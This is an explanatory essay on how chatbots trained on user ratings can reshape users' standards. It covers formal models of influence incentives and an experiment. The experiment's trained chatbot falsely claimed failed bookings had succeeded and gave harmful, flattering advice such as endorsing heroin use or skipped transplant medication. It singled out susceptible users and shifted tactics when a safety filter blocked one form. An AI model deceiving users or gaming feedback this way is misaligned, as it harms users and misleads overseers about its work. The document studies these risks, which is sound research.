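# How chatbots can change the values by which their users later rate them

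## How users of chatbots came to be their judges

The companies behind the best-known chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, rely on people's approval when they train a model and when they choose between two versions of it. Some of that approval comes from paid reviewers and some from users, who press a thumbs-up, leave a heart or come back the next day.

Users are an obvious choice to judge a chatbot, since the product is for them. But conversation with it can change what they believe, and months of use may change what they expect of a good answer. On a company's dashboard, ratings from users whose expectations have shifted look like anyone else's. How much evidence those ratings give that the chatbot is good depends on how its developers use approval to build it.

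### From contractors to users

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw model from Meta completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with stray facts about senators, gambling law and the calendar. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

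Much of that further training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and OpenAI trained a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the original model answered about 31,000 prompts, the preference model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

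The preference model turns comparisons into numbers. In the usual form it gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are predicted to be chosen equally often, and an answer that leads by one point is predicted to be chosen about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth or the reader's interests, so they affect the scores only as far as people's choices reflect them.

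Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly the choices of their contractors and researchers. OpenAI's customers had written most of the prompts but did not judge the answers.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and AI models now make many of the judgments that people once made. According to Lambert, preference training contributes mostly to style and to subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, says that human feedback still has a central role.

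People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so human feedback can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Lambert traces this bias to the raters and adds that it often lies outside the criteria that developers think to give them. Lambert's book also raises an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. A rater with no stake in the answer presumably has less reason to reward agreement.

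User feedback removes that separation, because the person who asks the question also rates the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, makes a reasonable case for accepting this. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their judgments may not match users' goals. Users provide their own signals through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the decision to continue a conversation, the mood of the next message, and a return visit the following day. A preference model can learn from these signals much as it learns from contractors' ratings. The main difference in Meta's version is that the model learns to predict whether a single reply received a heart, whereas InstructGPT's learned to predict which of several replies a contractor ranked higher.

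Companies measure users' approval again after training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an over-agreeable update to ChatGPT, describes how it runs an A/B test once a new version has passed internal checks. OpenAI gives the version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies, and their patterns of use. Lambert notes that some companies train future models on data of this kind, while others use it only to compare versions. Even a company that only compares versions is optimising for users' approval, though more slowly, if it repeatedly releases the version they like best.

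### The older problem with recommender systems

Computer scientists had met a similar problem in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program designed to maximise clicks can get more of them by finding things that people like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable.

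A system can learn to change its users without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulated news service designed so that readers' interests drift with the content they see. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs several recommenders in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Under the copying method, readers' interests moved earlier, faster and further. The performance measure was the same, but the intervals were long enough for recommenders that had altered their readers to score better. Such a training objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour includes changing the person who does the scoring. Krueger and colleagues warned that this incentive could arise wherever developers train on human feedback.

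Simulated users also responded this way in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved their preferences towards a single spot. One that optimised only for the next click did the same, though less strongly, so a short-term objective does not fully prevent the shift. Standard engagement figures do not detect either effect, because they count clicks under whatever preferences the user has by then.

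These are simulations in which the researchers made the users changeable. Russell wrote as if the process were already under way on social media, with grave political results. Carroll and colleagues were more careful, writing in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Asking people what they endorse

Clicks can mislead even about a user who has not changed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Their mathematical model divides the user of a platform into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item. The thoughtful self decides whether to leave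 only when the impulsive self is not interested. A platform can therefore lengthen visits by offering things that the thoughtful self values or by giving that self fewer chances to leave, and no one can tell which from session length alone.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described this kind of conflict in terms of first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug while wishing that the craving didn't have the power to make him take it. Counting his doses would suggest that he is happy to take the drug, but a conversation with him would quickly correct that impression.

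*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers of recommenders moved from measuring clicks, which had rewarded misleading headlines, to measuring time spent on a page, and later to using human labels and survey answers. Each measure had its own problems. Optimising for time spent in an app, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. These problems make it appealing to ask people what they endorse, meaning what they approve of on reflection and not merely what they like in the moment. The paper proposes showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and use, giving them time to reflect, and then asking how well it matches their goals. Parts of the technology industry have tried versions of this, called "the regret test".

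Reflection can correct impulse only if the product has not changed the user's reflective preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that these preferences represent what the user really wants and that the platform does not alter them. But Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with the addiction. The addict's endorsement is sincere, but an observer cannot tell from it whether the drug helped to produce it. The same doubt applies to third-order desires, fourth-order desires, and every level above them.

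*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to AI assistants with the example of Alice, an invented user. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries than by constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feels genuinely satisfied, and endorses the way the assistant influenced her. A survey taken at that point would record a success, even though Alice as she was at the start might have found the outcome horrifying.

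The later Alice may still be right. People also change for the better, and someone who has lost a prejudice will endorse the loss afterwards. Krueger and colleagues likewise accept changes in preference that come from good arguments or evidence. One can therefore conclude little from a changed user's favourable answer without knowing how the change came about or finding a judge whom it did not affect.

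### What is different about a chatbot

A recommender usually picks from things other people have made, whereas a chatbot composes a reply for one person and can immediately answer that person's objections. Those objections may even be about what makes a reply good. If a user complains that a reply was blunt, the chatbot might apologise or defend bluntness, and either response could affect what the user wants from the next reply.

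Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that the chatbot a person uses at the 500th exchange is meaningfully different from the one at the 10th, partly because of what that person has told it in between. Some people treat such a chatbot as a companion, confide in it and grieve when it changes. The paper offers a framework and no new measurements, but it identifies a problem with interpreting ratings. If a long-standing user's ratings rise, the chatbot may have adapted to the user or the user to the chatbot.

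Sharma and colleagues observe, however, that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Training on immediate reactions gives a chatbot little direct reward for changing a user over months. The incentive to influence users should grow if a company starts to reward return visits or users' satisfaction after long use.

Three different effects are easy to confuse here, and an example helps to separate them. A man has argued with his sister over the care of their father, and he asks a chatbot whether he was unfair. It replies that he was entirely in the right. He enjoys the reply and presses the thumbs-up, but it has not otherwise changed him, and he still thinks he was a little harsh.

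Suppose instead that the conversation convinces him that his sister has dodged her share of the work for years. His belief about her has changed, and the new belief may be true or false. He would still say that a good adviser hears both sides, and he would be annoyed to learn that this one had not.

After a winter of such conversations, he may come to feel that a good adviser takes his side. If the chatbot then asked how his sister saw the matter, the question would seem cold to him, and he would give the reply a thumbs-down. His standard of judgment, meaning the values and expectations by which he decides whether a reply is good, would have changed. If the chatbot caused this change and its maker then asks him to rate it, he is a shaped judge.

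Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could damage the person's beliefs by leading them to think that the forest is degraded scrubland, or damage their value judgment by pressing them, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above a forest they had cared about. Even a change in that value judgment is not a change in the standard by which the person rates chatbots, since people can change their minds about forests and still want candid advice.

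### The four links

For chatbots to corrupt their own report cards in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Use of the chatbot changes the user.
2. The change reaches the user's standard of judgment.
3. The changed user's ratings favour the system.
4. Those ratings steer training, or help to decide which version the company releases.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. It is unremarkable that using a chatbot changes people, since reading an encyclopedia does too. The change in their standards need not favour the chatbot, because long use might make them harder to please, as eating out often does with restaurants. Sycophancy can also spread without chatbots changing what users value, because people who have always liked flattery will reward it from the first day.

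The effect of using a chatbot on the standards by which users judge it is the hardest to observe. Neither a high rating nor a test of the user's current beliefs can establish it. The clearest evidence would come from having people rate the same replies before and after a long period of use, and comparing their ratings with those of similar people who had not used the chatbot.

An ordinary A/B test does not show whether earlier versions of a chatbot have changed what its users expect. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so a company can credit a difference in ratings to the new version. But if a year of using earlier versions has already changed everyone's expectations, both groups bring those expectations to the test, and the version that better fits them gets the higher ratings.

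## A formal model of a user whose standards the system can change

Most training methods represent what a person wants with a reward function, a single set of scores that stays fixed even if the person changes. In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues let the scores change, including in response to the AI system's own actions. Researchers can use their model to work out on paper when a system gains by changing the person who rates it.

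### The parts of the model

The model starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores that move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total score. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far, the action its next reply, and the score the user's rating.

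Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, which they write as θ (theta). It covers whatever in a person's head affects the scores they give, including values, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. The result is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user
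- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to the move from s to s′

The model differs most from the standard one in its transition rule T, because a single action can change both the world and the person who will score the next action. The reward functions also let people score situations they are not in, much as a sober person can decide who should hold the car keys after they have been drinking.

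For any one cognitive state θ, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. Sometimes one policy is best for every cognitive state that the user could reach. When no policy is, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous. The person's possible selves disagree, and someone has to choose whose scores count before "the best policy" means anything.

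People change even without software, so the paper defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. Under that policy, each course the user's cognitive state could take has some probability. A policy influences the user if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive, in the paper's strict sense, if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user. Influence in this sense need not be bad, since a good piano teacher also influences pupils.

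### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories, and he gives −100 when the system shows him one. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and in that influenced state he gives +100 for each further one it shows him. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

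That leaves the scores for doing nothing. The appendix describes Bob's case as mathematically identical to another one, in which doing nothing earns 10 from the natural self and −100 from the influenced self. (A table elsewhere in the appendix already has influence as the best policy at two steps, which fits a score of 0 better than 10. At three steps the winner is the same either way.) Suppose the system simply adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, whichever state he is in:

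| Steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over H steps, the total is 100 × (H − 2) if the system influences Bob and 10 × H if it doesn't. Influence therefore gives a lower total over one or two steps and a higher one from three onwards, and the gap keeps widening. Stopping once Bob has changed would lower the total, because influenced Bob gives −100 to the first step without a conspiracy theory.

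No policy is best for both versions of Bob. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he were to stop being one.

The same numbers could describe a chatbot whose user wants blunt criticism of each chapter of her first novel. If the chatbot is blunt, she gives each reply a lukewarm 10. It could instead gush and explain that great writers need readers who believe in them. She finds the first gushing reply useless and rates it −100, but the explanation persuades her. From the second chapter on, she rates praise 100 and would rate blunt criticism −100. In a two-chapter trial, the blunt chatbot has the higher total rating, 20 to 0. In a three-chapter trial, the gushing chatbot has the higher total, 100 to 30, and over ten chapters it leads by 800 to 100.

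A system can gain from changing a user even when the user's ranking of the options stays the same. In another example from the appendix, a user initially gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence, but gives 25 and 20 after being influenced. The user still prefers the system to do nothing, and by the same margin, but now scores both options 20 points higher. A system that maximizes the total score will therefore choose influence at every step except the last. Side-by-side comparisons would avoid this problem, because the formula behind preference models uses only the gap between two scores. They would not help with the novelist, who would pick different replies before and after the change.

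Carroll and colleagues object that adding the two Bobs' scores treats them as if they were on one scale, so that +100 from one cancels −100 from the other. This is their reply to the defence one could make that influenced Bob, if he enjoys himself that much, is perhaps really better off. If natural Bob is allowed to raise his penalty to prevent a longer campaign, influenced Bob can raise his reward in response, and the two can keep doing this without limit.

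The scores are invented, though someone in Bob's position might plausibly report them. The result depends on which scores are chosen. For example, if influenced Bob gave −100 to everything, influencing him would never be worthwhile for the system. The examples prove that an objective can fail, but they don't show how often real users change as Bob does.

### Whose scores count

Over three steps, Bob's totals depend heavily on which Bob does the judging:

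| Judge | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Scoring the system by the final self's standards is the most dangerous choice, because natural Bob's objection no longer counts at all. The system can then gain from influencing Bob even over a single step. It shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates the theory by his new standards, and the system receives a reward of 100 instead of 10.

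Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this arrangement by treating each token (a word or a piece of one) in a chatbot's reply as a step. Each token can shift the reviewer's frame of mind a little, and the reviewer judges the whole reply in the frame of mind they have reached by the end. Training can therefore reward a reply for winning the reviewer over by flattery, by an authoritative tone or by hiding information. They concede that this somewhat stretches the idea of a preference change. The comparison also assumes that reviewers return to the same starting point before each new reply. If the step is a whole reply instead, standard RLHF looks short-sighted, since it rewards the next reply and ignores those that follow.

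With paid reviewers, the incentive is to influence the reviewer. When users do the rating, the design of the feedback determines which of their standards count, since those standards can change during a conversation. If users rate every reply and the developer trains for the highest total over a conversation, each reply is judged by the standards the user holds at that moment. Rating the whole conversation after it ends applies the user's final standards throughout. A developer could also learn a user's preferences at the outset, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations judged by those initial preferences.

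These matches are approximate and assume, among other things, that the system can tell from the conversation what state the user is in. When it can't, training combines the scores of many people in many states, and according to the paper, there is little reason to expect the combination to balance them correctly.

### Trusting the original self

A system judged only by the user's initial preferences should gain nothing by changing them, but it can gain by keeping them from changing. If Bob is in his natural state when the system learns his preferences, the best policy leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a Bob whom the system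 has kept a conspiracy theorist may simply repeat that he likes being one.

In the chatbot example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Lock-in can happen without persuasion. The appendix describes a robot that works beside a human player in the cooking game Overcooked. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. Putting one onion in a pot would raise the player's taste for onion work from 0 to ½, out of a maximum of 1. A robot that judges everything by the player's original taste has a reason to prevent the player from adding that onion, even when adding it would raise the team's score.

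Judging outcomes by a user's initial values can also lead an assistant to change the user. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition steers him into poetry. He then dislikes the life, rating it −10 at each step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only the scores of his initial self, who wants to be a poet.

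*static vs dynamic alignment* argues that training will most likely produce systems aligned with what a person wanted at the time of training, but that systems that follow what the person wants now would be better. The nearest equivalent in a DR-MDP is a system that replans at every step according to what the user wants at that step. It would let Derek give up poetry. It would also leave natural Bob alone, but if something had already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

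A chatbot that follows a user's current wishes offers little protection if the company behind it can change those wishes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning each user's preferences separately, but warns that this could lead to "preference laundering", in which a system might, over long use, move people towards preferences with commercial or political value while appearing only to serve their wishes. The paper supports this warning with an argument and no formal result, but a DR-MDP can describe the process as a series of replies that each suit the current θ and together change it.

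### How far ahead the system looks

Converting Bob raises the system's total score only from the third step, so a developer might hope to prevent it by training systems that look one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this, for users with two cognitive states where the change between them is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after influencing the user than it ever could without doing so, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment scores will influence the user.

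The proof works because the loss from bringing about the change is fixed, while the total gain grows with every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, influence loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so it takes two later steps to make up the loss.

A short horizon rules out some influence, since a system cannot learn a ten-step plan if its training covers only five steps. Other kinds of influence, such as the paper's example of clickbait, get the most reward over a short horizon. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned and less pleased with later recommendations. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait to any reader who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to serve ordinary news, except that a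 system with information about when the session will end does best to serve clickbait at the last step, when lost trust cannot affect any later recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes it possible for a system to learn to addict users for higher reward.

There is also no reason to expect a horizon of intermediate length to be safe. In one of the paper's examples, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence earns less in total than doing nothing over horizons of up to 5 steps, more over horizons of 6 to 15, and less again from 16.

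It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system chose one video at a time, but its target included viewing later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results leads to the policy a long-term planner would have chosen, provided the system's predictions are accurate enough. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained on single replies could have a long horizon if the credit for each reply depends partly on whether the user comes back the next day.

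### The remaining objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. One scores outcomes using the user's initial standards, another uses the user's standards at each moment, and a third uses the user's final standards. A fourth, called "myopic", counts only the next step. The other four are designed to address the system's influence on the user's standards more directly.

The natural shifts objective evaluates the system by the standards the user would have had if the system had done nothing. Those standards can change as the user grows up, so this avoids some lock-in. But it gives up the chance to help people improve faster or further than they would have alone. It also fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left to himself, so his ambition still pushes him into poetry.

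The constrained objective adds up moment-by-moment scores but allows only policies under which the user changes exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out any influence on how the user changes, including most of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to do. In many of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

Under the privileged objective, the developer picks one cognitive state as the correct judge, such as the person with their biases removed. This works if the developer picks well, but the developer can no longer claim to be neutral. The chosen self may also favour actions that lead the real person away from it, as happens with Derek's ambition.

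The most original proposal is unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if every self would rather have it than have the system do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that a user in state θ would give policy π. Doing nothing always passes the test, so the full objective, ParetoUD, selects a passing policy that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The paper's example of success is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either choice. Influencing Bob fails the test because, over three steps, natural Bob scores it at −300 and being left alone at 30.

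The best policy under each objective, for a Bob and a Derek who start out uninfluenced and a news reader who still trusts the recommender, comes out as follows:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self at each moment | Influence | Do nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final self | Influence | Push into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial self | Do nothing | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
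| Myopic | Do nothing | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Push into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |
| Privileged | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | News |

The paper counts ordinary news as inaction, so the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid failure in all three cases by taking no action. Some people would rather be an unhappy poet, so whether the other results are failures is partly a matter of opinion, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

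Unanimity also gets harder to reach as systems become more persuasive. The rule rejects a policy if the user would object to it in any cognitive state that some policy could produce, even a state that only gross manipulation would bring about. If doing nothing means staying silent, and a chatbot could turn the novelist into someone who prefers silence to any criticism, that possibility alone stops it from criticising her now.

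### What counts as doing nothing, and as harm

It is unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot. It might be silence, a refusal, a plain answer or the reply last year's model would have given. In the novelist's story, blunt criticism was the neutral option, but blunt criticism shapes a writer too. Social media researchers have the same difficulty, and have compared recommendation algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues call their own choice of baseline, ordinary news, somewhat arbitrary. The definition of influence, the natural shifts objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all need a neutral baseline, but the totals in Bob's table can be calculated from the scores alone.

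A more basic limit is that a rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob's case the same as any other with the same mathematics. In one such case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she would want the nudges even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob.

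The paper argues that in practice it will be very hard to get everything relevant out of users and into the scores, even if a more complete model could distinguish Bob from Diana. This seems right for ratings in particular, because a thumbs-up from Diana, who is energised, looks the same as one from Bob, who has been influenced.

The symbol θ covers both a user's beliefs and the user's standard of judgment. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they doubt that existing methods of learning preferences can separate the two. So a proof that a system gains by changing θ does not prove that it gains by changing the user's standard, since the change may be in the user's beliefs.

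*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on DR-MDPs and divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The identity layer includes long-held standards and commitments, so a person's idea of a good adviser would roughly belong there. The model could represent a chatbot that satisfies a user's short-term wish for comfort while slowly changing the standard by which they judge advice. Kanwal and Tran also propose a cap on how far a system may shift its user's preferences, relative to a baseline policy. A developer would still have to choose the baseline and measure the layers separately in real people.

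Other researchers influence raters on purpose. The preference models used in RLHF assume that people choose between options in a particular way, but people often don't. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) keeps the assumption of one true reward function and tries to bring people's stated preferences closer to what the training method assumes. This could make ratings easier to interpret if what people want stays fixed while they learn to express it. In a DR-MDP, however, teaching people how to rate is itself an action that can change θ.

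## A training experiment with simulated users who can be won over

Bob's case shows that a training objective can reward a system for influencing people, but not that ordinary training would find such a strategy, especially if the chatbot starts out well behaved. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by simulating the whole loop. A chatbot talked to simulated users, the users rated it, the researchers retrained it on the ratings, and the new version talked to more users. Some companies had already retrained chatbots on feedback from real users. The new finding was how harmful the resulting behaviour could become. Earlier work on training language models had documented only relatively mild sycophancy, according to the abstract of a workshop version of the paper.

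The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that already had safety training. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which made it small even in 2024. Language models also played the users. In three of the four settings, the chatbot was trained to get good ratings from a copy of the Llama model as it was before the experiment.

### How the loop worked

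Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a message from an invented user. Every round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to thousands of these users, giving each of them one or two replies.
2. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10, from that user's point of view.
3. The researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
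4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The adjusted chatbot then began the next round with new situations. The researchers stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

KTO suits user feedback because it needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. The contractors who trained InstructGPT compared several answers to the same prompt, which users rarely do. The researchers wanted the simulated users to give a thumbs up or down directly, but the models were very bad at giving them as sparingly as people do, so the researchers used a ten-point scale as an intermediate step.

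Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. Its replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones that users rated highly. A simpler method, which only imitates the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour more slowly and less reliably, so a quirk of KTO is unlikely to be the cause.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the first runs, every user had a weakness that the chatbot could exploit. Before training, the chatbot showed almost no problematic behaviour, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

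In the therapy-talk conversations, simulated users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft and want to hear that they can continue. Before training, the chatbot advised against it. After training, it told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also encouraged a pharmacist who planned to steal medication and sell it for gambling money, and gave tips on avoiding detection.

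In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, a hotel room or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always fails with an error message that the user cannot see. The original model mentioned the problem and tended to get a low rating for it. The trained model often claimed success. For example, it congratulated a couple on an anniversary table it had not booked. At other times it questioned whether the user wanted to go, or asked for further details as if nothing had gone wrong.

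In the politics setting, users ask questions that hint at their opinions. After training, the chatbot agreed with even the most extreme opinions. When one user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary for social change, the chatbot cited Stalin as an example of effective leadership.

In the setting for advice on an action, by contrast, users are undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and the chatbot's reply can influence their decision. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The trained chatbot left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action. In one conversation, it assured a transplant patient that missing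 just one dose of anti-rejection medication wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling liberated, and the chatbot said how happy it was.

The researchers also asked the trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. Some of this text openly described exploiting a user's weakness, but far more of it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The prompt pushed the models hard to keep justifying themselves, so the text is weak evidence of what produced the replies. Still, a chatbot can evidently give manipulative advice without first writing a plan to manipulate.

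### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a hard truth than have a bad habit excused, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed harmful behaviour, while the others preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries. The chatbot received notes on each user, much like the memory feature of a commercial product, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

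Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the other 98% normally. The researchers illustrated this with Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. They wrote two versions of his notes, identical except for his character traits. In one, Mateo was receptive to feedback about his anger, and the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes. In the other, he believed that the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

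Susceptible users received harmful replies about as often when such users were rare as when they were common. In a blog post about the experiment, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data, just as a language model can discuss Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If that is right, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could learn a lot from a tiny minority of them.

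The chatbot would still have to recognise susceptible users, and the notes made this easy. In follow-up experiments, the researchers made half the users susceptible and varied the clues. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" in the earlier notes had made it more cautious. In another, both groups began identically, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest. A chatbot that has to guess will act on its guesses less often if susceptible users are rare, because it loses a good rating when it guesses wrong. The follow-ups don't show whether it could pick out a 2% minority without notes.

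### Safeguards and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but in therapy conversations the chatbot still learned from the borderline replies that the filter let through. The slightly worse of these replies earned higher ratings, and the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from that pattern. Eventually the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. In the booking setting, the filter stopped false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, it warned a user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles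 for several films can be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the filter removes one form of manipulation but the chatbot is still rewarded for finding another.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The version of the paper that Williams and colleagues published in 2025 gives these scores, where higher is worse:

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in comments on users' work | Toxic text |
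|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on an action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

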